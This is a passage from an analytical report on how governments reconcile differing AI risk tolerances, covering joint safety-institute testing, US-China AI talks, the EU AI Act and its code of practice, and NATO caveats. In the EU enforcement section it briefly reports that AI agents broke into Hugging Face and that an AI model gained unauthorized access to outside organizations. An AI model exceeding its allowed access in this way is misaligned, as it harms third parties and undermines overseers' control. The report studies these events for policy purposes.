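The survey is better evidence about experts than about governments. Only 24% of respondents worked in the public sector, and nearly half lived in the United States or the UK. Schuett and colleagues also concede that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. None of the 98 statements concerned how to combine countries' differing risk tolerances, which the Seoul signatories would have had to work out.

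### How the safety institutes test together

Cooperation on testing has gone further. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU affirmed the value of joint safety research in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Several of them had set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It has no power to approve or block a model.

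The US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. In their joint report, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. The gap was four challenges, so a different set might have narrowed or reversed it. The institutes compared o1 with other models and left the release decision to OpenAI.

The whole network's joint tests have mostly been about method. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes an exercise in which Singapore's institute and eight other members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judges that graded the answers also varied in how well they matched human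 reviewers. A country that tested only in English could therefore approve a model whose safeguards fail for its own population. In a later exercise on AI agents, the members again focused on problems with the tests rather than on ranking the models.

Agencies can agree on testing methods without agreeing on an acceptable risk because each remains free to decide what to do with the result. Suppose a strict agency restricts any model that completes at least 1 in 10 simulated attacks, and a laxer one restricts only those that complete at least 5 in 10. If a model completes 3 in 10 in a joint test, the strict agency restricts it and the other doesn't, and both know that the difference comes from their risk tolerances. Separate tests could accidentally reverse these decisions. The strict agency might give the model too little computing time, see no successes and allow it, while the laxer agency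 might give it more time, see 6 in 10 and restrict it.

Joint testing also saves money and expertise, since few countries can build good tests for every danger and language. It restricts members very little, which probably explains much of its success but also means it may not make anyone safer unless some member acts on the results. A government can still protect its own companies by arguing for an easier test.

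### What the United States and China wrote down

The United States and China trust each other less than the members of the network do. When their officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the two countries planned a new round of talks for mid-September 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. One analyst expected them to look for basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

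The main written result came later that month, after Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. According to China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "Super Intelligence" where China's uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

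Neither text contains a threshold or defines "incident" or "frontier model". Later claims went further, but they were based mostly on statements by US officials.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | Regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments |
| Late September | Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
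| November 10 | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation |
| November 19 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks after meeting Xi |
| November 20 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech by Bessent, which was the closest to what the safety institutes do. If the speech leads to a real exchange, the two countries could compare test results without first agreeing on how much risk to accept. But rivals have to be more careful than allies about what they share, because the other side can also learn something about how to carry out a cyberattack or biological attack from a good test for one.

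The "joint guardrails" are harder to interpret. Trump gave no details, and China's account referred instead to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump could oppose worldwide regulation and still want a few limits with China, but nobody outside the talks can tell which ones.

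Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Both an officer who checks every target and one who approves a thousand at once would count as involved in the decision.

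### Whether a short list of dangers is enough

The article that GCSP republished is hopeful about cooperation. It names four dangers that governments with very different politics repeatedly raise: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. Any of these could badly hurt rival governments, so each has a reason to cooperate whatever it thinks of the other. The article also describes rough agreement that models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP deserve attention and should be tested before release. It argues that cooperation on civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps.

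Scientists from China and the West had proposed a similar list in March 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce, cover weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying, power-seeking and deception. The scientists' list omits mass manipulation, and the Seoul ministers' examples leave out cyberattacks. Weapons and loss of human control appear in all three lists, so they are probably the safest places for negotiators to start.

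A shared list of dangers still leaves each country to decide how much of each danger it will accept. One of the scientists' red lines is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. By December 2026, OpenAI's models had taken over a hardened test network unaided, and its agents had already broken into Hugging Face. AI has arguably crossed that line, but no government was obliged to respond, because none had adopted the line or said how large a loss counts as serious.

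The proposed compute band gives a number, but only for deciding which models to examine first. It also reflects less agreement than it appears to, since the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the band's lower limit. A government would need access to data centers or company records to check a rival's figures, and neither September text provides for that.

Without a shared definition of which incidents to report, the US and China could misread each other's silence on the incident channel. Suppose the US warned China of any AI incident that caused more than $100 million in damage, while China warned the US only above $10 billion. The US would report a $1 billion incident, but China wouldn't report an identical one. The US might then suspect concealment, although China had followed its own rule. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*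 (2026) adds that public statements don't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Observers in both countries doubt that goodwill between the leaders will fill these gaps. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, and fears that strategic competition will overshadow the talks. The US tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chips are one of the few things the US could offer in return for a stricter limit, so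 it seems to be withholding its best incentive.

The objection is a strong reason not to call the short list a common threshold, but a weaker reason not to have the list or the channel. A warning can prevent one country from mistaking another's runaway model for a deliberate attack, even if the two countries have never agreed on an acceptable risk. The easiest number to agree on may be the size of incident that each side must report, since reporting is a smaller sacrifice for a country than holding back a model. The GCSP article suggests a deadline of about 72 hours and a list of reportable events that includes stolen model weights and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm. Even this would take some trust, because a country that reports stolen weights to its main rival also reveals that its security has failed.

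## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union went further than the Seoul governments by passing a binding law, although the law's numerical threshold for AI models is based on computation rather than risk. The AI Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024 and applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including American ones. The EU's 27 governments and its elected Parliament had to approve the same text despite wanting different levels of caution. They agreed on a tiered system, then reopened part of the deal in 2026.

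### What Parliament and the governments wanted

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, drafted the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT became popular, policymakers decided to cover the underlying models as well, as Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* The Act calls these general-purpose models, though people often called them foundation models during the negotiations.

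Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments vote, wanted to regulate these models differently. According to a Council negotiating note, the governments wanted rules for general-purpose systems that companies might build into high-risk applications, and would have let the Commission adjust those rules later. Parliament wanted requirements for the foundation models themselves. It also wanted the same duties for all of them, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023).

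Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, sought a compromise with stricter duties for some models. But at a meeting on November 9, 2023, France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said the Act's chances at that moment were "maybe 0% or 10%", quoted in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

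In a joint paper on November 18, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and a new body could check them. There would be no penalties at first. Later penalties would require repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

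The governments argued that the risk comes from how people use AI, not from the technology. This is a good argument for some harms. A model that sometimes leaves out a detail does little damage when it summarizes news but could kill someone when it summarizes a patient's allergies, so it makes sense to regulate the hospital's use. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack will ignore rules about applications, so only the developer's safeguards can stop the attack at the planning stage.

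They also had commercial reasons. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to play in the "top AI league". IAPP reported that France and Germany argued the planned rules would hurt domestic companies such as the French startup Mistral. Better evidence about where AI risks arise might have changed the first argument, but not the wish to protect a national industry.

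### Two tiers and a number

The Commission circulated a compromise the day after the joint paper, according to *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). The talks were still stuck on November 27, according to *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* (Agence Europe). The final round opened on December 6 and took more than 37 hours of discussion. Negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours.

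| | General-purpose models | Models that pose systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of all such models, with exemptions for open-source ones | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including open-source ones |
| Main duties | Keep technical documentation, respect copyright law, publish a summary of the training content | The same, and also test the model, attack its safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

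Systemic risk here means a risk to society at large. Agence Europe judged that Parliament seemed to have prevailed on this part, since the duties were binding. But the three governments also gained a lot, because most models would have only light duties and developers could still use codes to show that they comply with the law.

A developer can tell in advance which tier a model will be in. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses the threshold. This considerably changes the developer's legal duties, although the extra data hardly changes the danger.

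Negotiators could agree on this compute threshold without agreeing on a level of risk. To set a risk threshold, they would have had to estimate the probability of a disaster from models that did not exist yet and state publicly how much death or damage they would accept. A compute threshold only determines which developers have to look for risks and reduce them. Each side could probably also expect the figure to suit it. A government worried about its own startups could hope that most of their models would stay below the threshold, and members of Parliament could expect the largest American models to exceed it.

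During the negotiations, Google had warned in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that such thresholds "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk". Google had an obvious interest in avoiding the upper tier, but the objection is sound, especially if regulators treat every model below the threshold as safe.

Gibson Dunn credits the Commission with the tiered approach, but accounts of the final talks do not seem to name who chose the 10²⁵ threshold. After the deal, an EU official said the scientific literature placed the most modern models at about that level, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The official would not say whether models such as GPT-4 crossed the threshold, because companies would have to measure their own computation. The official's explanation suggests that the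 negotiators chose the number to capture the leading models of 2023, not to match a particular amount of harm.

A model above the number is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can place a model below the number in the upper tier. The Commission can also raise or lower the number or add other measures as the technology changes. This is faster than passing a new law, though Parliament and the Council can object. The power to revise the number probably made it easier to accept, since no one had to agree to it permanently.

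There are reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. If developers use computation three times as efficiently each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after three years a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 4 × 10²³. The threshold would have to be lowered to catch it. But companies also spend more on computation each year, so the threshold catches more models that are ordinary by current standards, which is a reason to raise it. Negotiators have to decide whether it is worse to miss capable models or to catch ordinary ones, which brings back the disagreement about risk that the compute figure had let them avoid.

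### How the voting rules shaped the deal

The Council adopts laws of this kind by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must vote in favor, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because both percentages are calculated from the whole EU.

Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population. Without them, the other 24 states would represent only about 53%, well short of the required 65%. The three still needed one ally, of any size, because the EU's treaty requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* was therefore only nearly right in describing the three as able to form a blocking minority. In late November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) foresaw no qualified majority for binding rules on foundation models.

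The rules needed only a qualified majority of the 27 governments, which means at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so the least strict government could not block them alone as it could have under unanimity. If Germany had been the only opponent, the other 26 states, with about 81% of the population, could have outvoted it. The governments' joint position therefore tends to follow what the state that completes the majority will accept, and that state may be far stricter than the least strict one. The population requirement gives large countries much more weight than small ones.

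The three governments also needed Parliament to approve the same text by a majority of the votes cast. Parliament wanted binding rules and could reject a law that contained only a code of conduct.

No EU rules for foundation models existed yet, so without a deal the models would have stayed unregulated, much as the three governments wanted. Hovi and Sprinz expect the least ambitious party to do well in this kind of situation. However, the negotiators were bargaining over the whole Act, and a failure would also have left the governments without the common rules on uses of AI, which they had supported. Parliament could therefore demand binding duties for models in return for a package that both sides wanted. The ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the result in February 2024, although a qualified majority would have been enough.

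### What the exemptions bought

The second part of the December talks covered security, where the governments had the stronger position. Parliament had wanted to ban the police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other bodily features. The governments obtained exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks, finding victims and locating people suspected of serious crimes. Agence Europe also reports an emergency procedure that lets the police use a high-risk tool before it has passed safety checks.

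The largest exemption covers military and defense uses. CEPA's *Landmark AI deal will Europe succeed as the world's digital regulator* describes it as part of a trade in which Parliament won restrictions on sorting people by traits such as race, political opinions or religious beliefs. Another exemption, for national security, also covers outside contractors, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act*.

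Parliament may have given up less than this suggests. National security is largely a matter for the member states under the EU's treaties, so the governments were unlikely to accept EU limits on it. Still, the exemption made the Act easier for them to sign, because a defense ministry that wanted to take more risk with AI did not have to persuade the other 26 countries or change its plans.

The exemption depends on how people use a system. A company that sells one model to both the public and an army must still meet the Act's requirements for that model, but a system it supplies only for military use is exempt. Organizations that may have the strongest reasons to accept risk can therefore set their own limits.

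In an example with invented figures, civilian AI systems add 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and exempt military systems add 0.4. If the Act removes three-quarters of the civilian risk, the total falls from 1.2 points to 0.6, and military systems account for two-thirds of what remains. Making the civilian rules stricter would bring less and less benefit. But if the governments would have rejected the Act without the exemption, Parliament halved the total risk by accepting the exemption.

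Civilian companies got exemptions too. Gibson Dunn notes that a developer can decide through its own assessment that its system is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Authorities can check that assessment and fine a developer that misclassified its system to avoid the duties. This lowers compliance costs for harmless products, but it also lets the least careful developers be the first to judge their own systems.

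### A common procedure without a common tolerance

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, but does not say how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains how developers can comply. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

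Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter concerns risk tolerance. According to a paraphrase by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, signatories must set clear, measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk they will accept. They must also explain how these thresholds guide their decisions and why the approach is safe, and add a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail.

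All signatories therefore follow the same procedure, but each chooses its own tolerance. Suppose one company accepts a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per year and uses a safety margin of two, so it holds back any model whose estimated risk exceeds 1 in 200. Another company accepts 1 in 10,000 and uses a margin of ten, so its limit is 1 in 100,000. The first company's limit is 500 times as high, yet both could satisfy the measure if they justified their choices well enough.

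The companies' promise in Seoul had the same gap, but under the code, a regulator can read the justification and ask for a better one. Defending a limit of 1 in 100 to an expert is harder than publishing it on a website. The required safety margin also gives a company less reason to leave uncertainty out of its estimates.

The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks from 2025 with this measure. Most companies described their capability thresholds in words and did not explain how they had chosen them. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Elon Musk's company xAI did set numerical targets. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These targets are measurable, but xAI did not link them to any way that harm could occur,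 so they do not show how much risk it accepts. The institute found no safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

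These objections were mostly about copyright, legal scope and cost. Few companies had reason to object to the level of risk, because the code let them choose it. If Measure 4.1 had set a numerical threshold, fewer companies might well have signed the code.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show compliance in another way. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and other developers can expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This gives reluctant companies a reason to sign. The arrangement would work less well if the Commission treated everyone the same in practice, or if signing protected a company from hard questions about a very loose risk tolerance.

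### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, spent that year talking with developers. The delay in effect gave France, Germany and Italy the period without penalties they had asked for in 2023.

The Office can now demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require better safeguards, restrict sales or order a developer to withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion, thousands of times the maximum for a violation of California's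 SB 53.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the European Commission, describes technical dialogues with developers as the "first tool of choice" and its new enforcement powers as a backup. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must present its preliminary findings and let the developer respond, according to a regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

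On August 24, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Asking many companies at once helps the Office compare them before anything has gone wrong, and might show, for example, that two signatories accept very different risks from similar models.

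The Office soon had two serious incidents to examine. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

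Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin reports that some argue its exemption for research puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the upper tier protects people from a dangerous model only after its release, and a company could set a strict threshold for release while taking almost any risk before it. The Commission evidently reads the law more broadly, since it asked whether companies test their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

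Even with a broad reading, the Office would find it hard to punish a company for having a high risk tolerance. It can fine a developer that hides information or fails to reduce a serious risk. But if a developer openly argues that a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe is acceptable, the Act sets no numerical limit that the Office could cite in response. The Office would have to show that the developer's justification or safeguards were inadequate.

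The Office could create a common floor gradually through individual cases. A developer under investigation can offer to strengthen its safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. If the Office accepted one company's promise to isolate its test systems more strictly, other companies would know roughly what the Office expects, and the Office could ask them for the same. The floor would consist of required safeguards instead of a stated level of risk.

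The Office may lack the staff for this. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk summarizes an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Without such checks, a developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stay out of the upper tier by reporting 9 × 10²⁴.

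The Office has few staff, so it also has to choose which risks to examine first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Parliament, feared that the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The Office might therefore enforce the Act less strictly when the EU needs a trade deal with the US.

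### How much of the deal survived 2026

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, education and border control, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready by then. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed delaying the rules as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council agreed on the package on May 7, 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the main changes.

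| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | Duties begin on December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys | Duties begin on August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery | No longer directly under the Act; the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules |
| Other products with overlapping safety laws | The Commission can limit the Act where another law already has similar requirements |
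| AI that makes fake sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material | New ban from December 2, 2026 |

The amendments became law before the original deadline could take effect. Parliament approved them in mid-June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* later confirmed that they had entered into force.

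Parliament and the governments had swapped positions since 2023. Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, now wanted to move twelve product laws out of the Act's direct scope, and the governments resisted. A first attempt at a deal failed on April 28. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from April 30, records "near unanimous opposition" in the Council to moving any of the laws. It lists four options for the next round, the last of which is to move only the machinery law. The governments accepted that option a week later.

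Germany had pushed hard for the exemption. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German executives to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket", Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Germany had little support in the Council, but the center-right in Parliament wanted even more, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. A country that cannot win over the other governments may therefore still get its way if it has allies in Parliament. Kokalari denied that the exemption was a concession only to Germany, and said many European companies had complained that the rules for machines were confusing.

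The approaching deadline also helped those who wanted changes. The rule was about to take effect without the standards that companies needed, so even its supporters wanted a delay. Supporters of an existing rule can usually refuse to amend it, but these had to offer something in return for the delay, and Parliament could hold out for more than a new date.

Supporters of the amendments think they fixed rules that would not have worked. They can cite the missing standards and the fact that manufacturers would have had to prove one machine safe under two laws. Some critics think the changes were too small. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE told Bracy that makers of medical devices would still face overlapping duties.

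Others see the amendments as a retreat under pressure from industry and governments. The consumer organization BEUC told Bracy that the amendments removed critical AI systems from the rules and let the Commission weaken other protections later. On this view, companies learned that they can escape a duty by complaining before it takes effect.

The delay looks mostly like a practical fix, because companies can hardly prove they comply with standards that nobody has written. The machinery exemption is harder to defend this way, because a delay would have solved the problem of missing standards for machines too, and nearly every government had opposed the exemption shortly before accepting it. But the package also tightened some rules by adding the new ban and giving companies three months instead of six to label AI-generated content. It kept a duty to register systems that developers consider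 exempt from the high-risk category.

The amount of protection lost through the machinery exemption depends on what replaces the Act's requirements. The Commission has until August 2, 2028, when the Act's duties begin for other products, to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. If the new requirements are as strict as the Act's and arrive on time, workers near an AI-controlled machine will be about as well protected as they would have been under the Act.

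The amendments did not change when the duties for general-purpose models apply or when the AI Office could begin to enforce them. The rules for these models, which nearly failed in 2023, therefore proved more durable than the rules for high-risk uses. One likely reason is that their strictest duties fall on a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect manufacturers across Europe who can complain to their own governments. The flexibility of the model rules may also have helped, since a company that can choose its own risk tolerance has less reason to campaign against them.

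The high-risk duties may be hard to bring into force on schedule. Suppose a manufacturer can prepare early for €1 million or rush at the last minute for €1.5 million, and pays nothing for now if the deadline moves again. Waiting is cheaper on average if the manufacturer thinks the chance of another delay is more than one in three. If many companies wait, few will be ready in December 2027, and their governments will again have grounds to ask for more time.

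## NATO allies with different limits on force and on AI

NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, which means they keep talking until they reach a decision all of them can accept. Unlike EU governments, they cannot outvote one another. According to NATO (2023), consensus has been the only basis for its decisions since 1949 and applies in every committee, including its main political body, the North Atlantic Council. The members accept very different amounts of risk in using force and AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't narrow these differences, since it exempts military systems. Members have kept working together mostly by letting each country attach its own limits to a common decision.

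### How 32 countries agree

NATO decides by consensus out of custom. FOI's *NATO decision-making* (2024), a paper from Sweden's defense research agency, points out that the alliance's founding treaty does not mention consensus. Allies reach it partly through the "silence procedure", in which officials circulate a text with a deadline and the text passes unless a member objects in time. A government can therefore let a decision through without voting for it. In 1999, Greece was very uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia over Kosovo, but it chose not to object because it knew its allies wanted to act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress.

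NATO does not carry out a military operation unless its members agree to it, so the most reluctant member has a veto. The silence procedure makes that veto a little harder to use, because the reluctant member has to object explicitly to stop the others.

NATO also needs its members' equipment and procedures to work together, so that one country's tanker can refuel another's jets. Its main tool for this is the standardization agreement, in which members agree to apply a common standard in whole or in part. Under the procedure in NATO (2022), each government answers a draft in one of six ways.

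| Response | What it means | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Full agreement, with a timetable | Counts in favor |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | General agreement, but the country will not fully apply some parts | Counts in favor |
| Ratifying, future implementation | Full agreement, without a timetable | Counts in favor |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | General agreement with exceptions, without a timetable | Counts in favor |
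| Not ratifying | Disagreement, or inability to apply the standard | Abstention, unless the country also objects, which stops the process |
| Not participating | The country has no stake, no staff to study the draft or no wish to join | Abstention |

The committee in charge decides in advance how much support a NATO standard needs. If the standard gets that support and nobody objects, members have ten more working days to object before it takes effect. A country that ratifies with reservations must describe which parts it will not apply, and the standards include a page for these reservations. The country can update its answer at any time. NATO reviews each standard at least every five years and considers the reservations when it does.

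Reservations let the members adopt a more demanding standard than they could if everyone had to accept all of it. Suppose a standard has ten requirements, and ten of NATO's 32 members each reject a different one. If the standard could include only requirements that every member accepts, it would include none of them. With reservations, it includes all ten, and 31 members apply each one.

Letting NATO members ratify a standard with exceptions fails when many of them reject the same requirement. If 20 countries ratify a standard but all 20 make an exception for its one expensive part, the agreement changes little in practice.

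### Caveats in Afghanistan

National caveats are limits that governments place on what their troops may do in a joint mission, much as reservations limit a country's acceptance of a standard. NATO led the main international force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014, and many governments restricted their troops there. Estimates from around 2009 range from 50 to 80 known caveats. Tidey's *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* describes limits on where troops could go, which weapons they could use and when they could use them. Another common caveat requires a country's senior officer to get permission from home before joining a new operation. Germany kept most of its soldiers in the relatively quiet north and sent them elsewhere only in exceptional cases.

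Some caveats were unwritten. These were much harder to plan around than written ones, because a commander might learn of them only when a unit turned down a task.

A few caveats can leave most of a force unable to do a particular task. Suppose 60% of a commander's units may leave their region, 60% may fight at night and 60% may join an attack. If these restrictions are independent of one another, only about 22% of the units can join a night attack in another region. If the same cautious countries impose all three, 60% can. The number of caveats is therefore a poor measure of how much they hamper an operation.

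Caveats also affected which countries bore the losses. Canada, whose troops fought mainly in the dangerous province of Kandahar, lost 158 soldiers from a force that peaked at roughly 2,900. Germany lost 59 from a peak of roughly 5,300. Relative to peak size, Canada's losses were almost five times as high. The comparison does not isolate the effect of caveats, because Kandahar would have been more dangerous than the north under any rules. But Germany's geographic limit was itself a caveat that left the more dangerous regions to others.

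NATO leaders discussed their different limits on force at a summit in Riga in 2006. Tidey reports that the talks achieved little, though members promised to help one another's troops in an emergency. That promise served as a common minimum. Beyond it, each ally kept its own limits and the commander assigned tasks to fit them, which is a tiered approach. A single rule for all allies would have ruled out many operations if it was strict, and might have led some parliaments to bring their troops home if it was permissive.

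### The dispute over fighter aircraft

NATO allies argued again about their different limits on force in the fall of 2025, after nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace in September and other intrusions followed over Estonia, Romania and Denmark. Allied pilots help patrol this region under different national rules. One country may let its pilots shoot down an object based on radar readings, while another requires them to see it first.

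In this example with invented figures, three allies send aircraft to the same border. A drone flies at 180 kilometers an hour, or three kilometers a minute.

| Ally | What the pilot needs before firing | Time from alarm to permission | Distance the drone covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A radar reading | 10 minutes | 30 km |
| B | A radar reading and a clear view of the object | 15 minutes | 45 km |
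| C | A radar reading, a clear view and a call home | 35 minutes | 105 km |

If the drone is heading for a power station 40 kilometers inside the border, only A's aircraft can stop it in time. The commander can assign A's aircraft to the border and C's to a city 150 kilometers inland, so that all three allies contribute. If everyone followed C's rule, nobody could protect the power station. Applying A's rule to everyone might lead C to withdraw its aircraft, and would raise the risk of shooting down a civilian plane by mistake. But the tiered arrangement depends on having enough of A's aircraft. On a night when they are all under repair, the power station is unprotected even though the commander has plenty of other jets.

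Most defense ministers who met in Brussels that October wanted fewer caveats in the region. Ruben Brekelmans of the Netherlands called for a single set of rules. Pål Jonson of Sweden recommended his country's approach, in which the pilot decides. Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, argued that caveats on fighter jets kept the alliance's top commander from responding immediately. These officials mostly seemed to want to harmonize the rules by having the stricter countries relax theirs.

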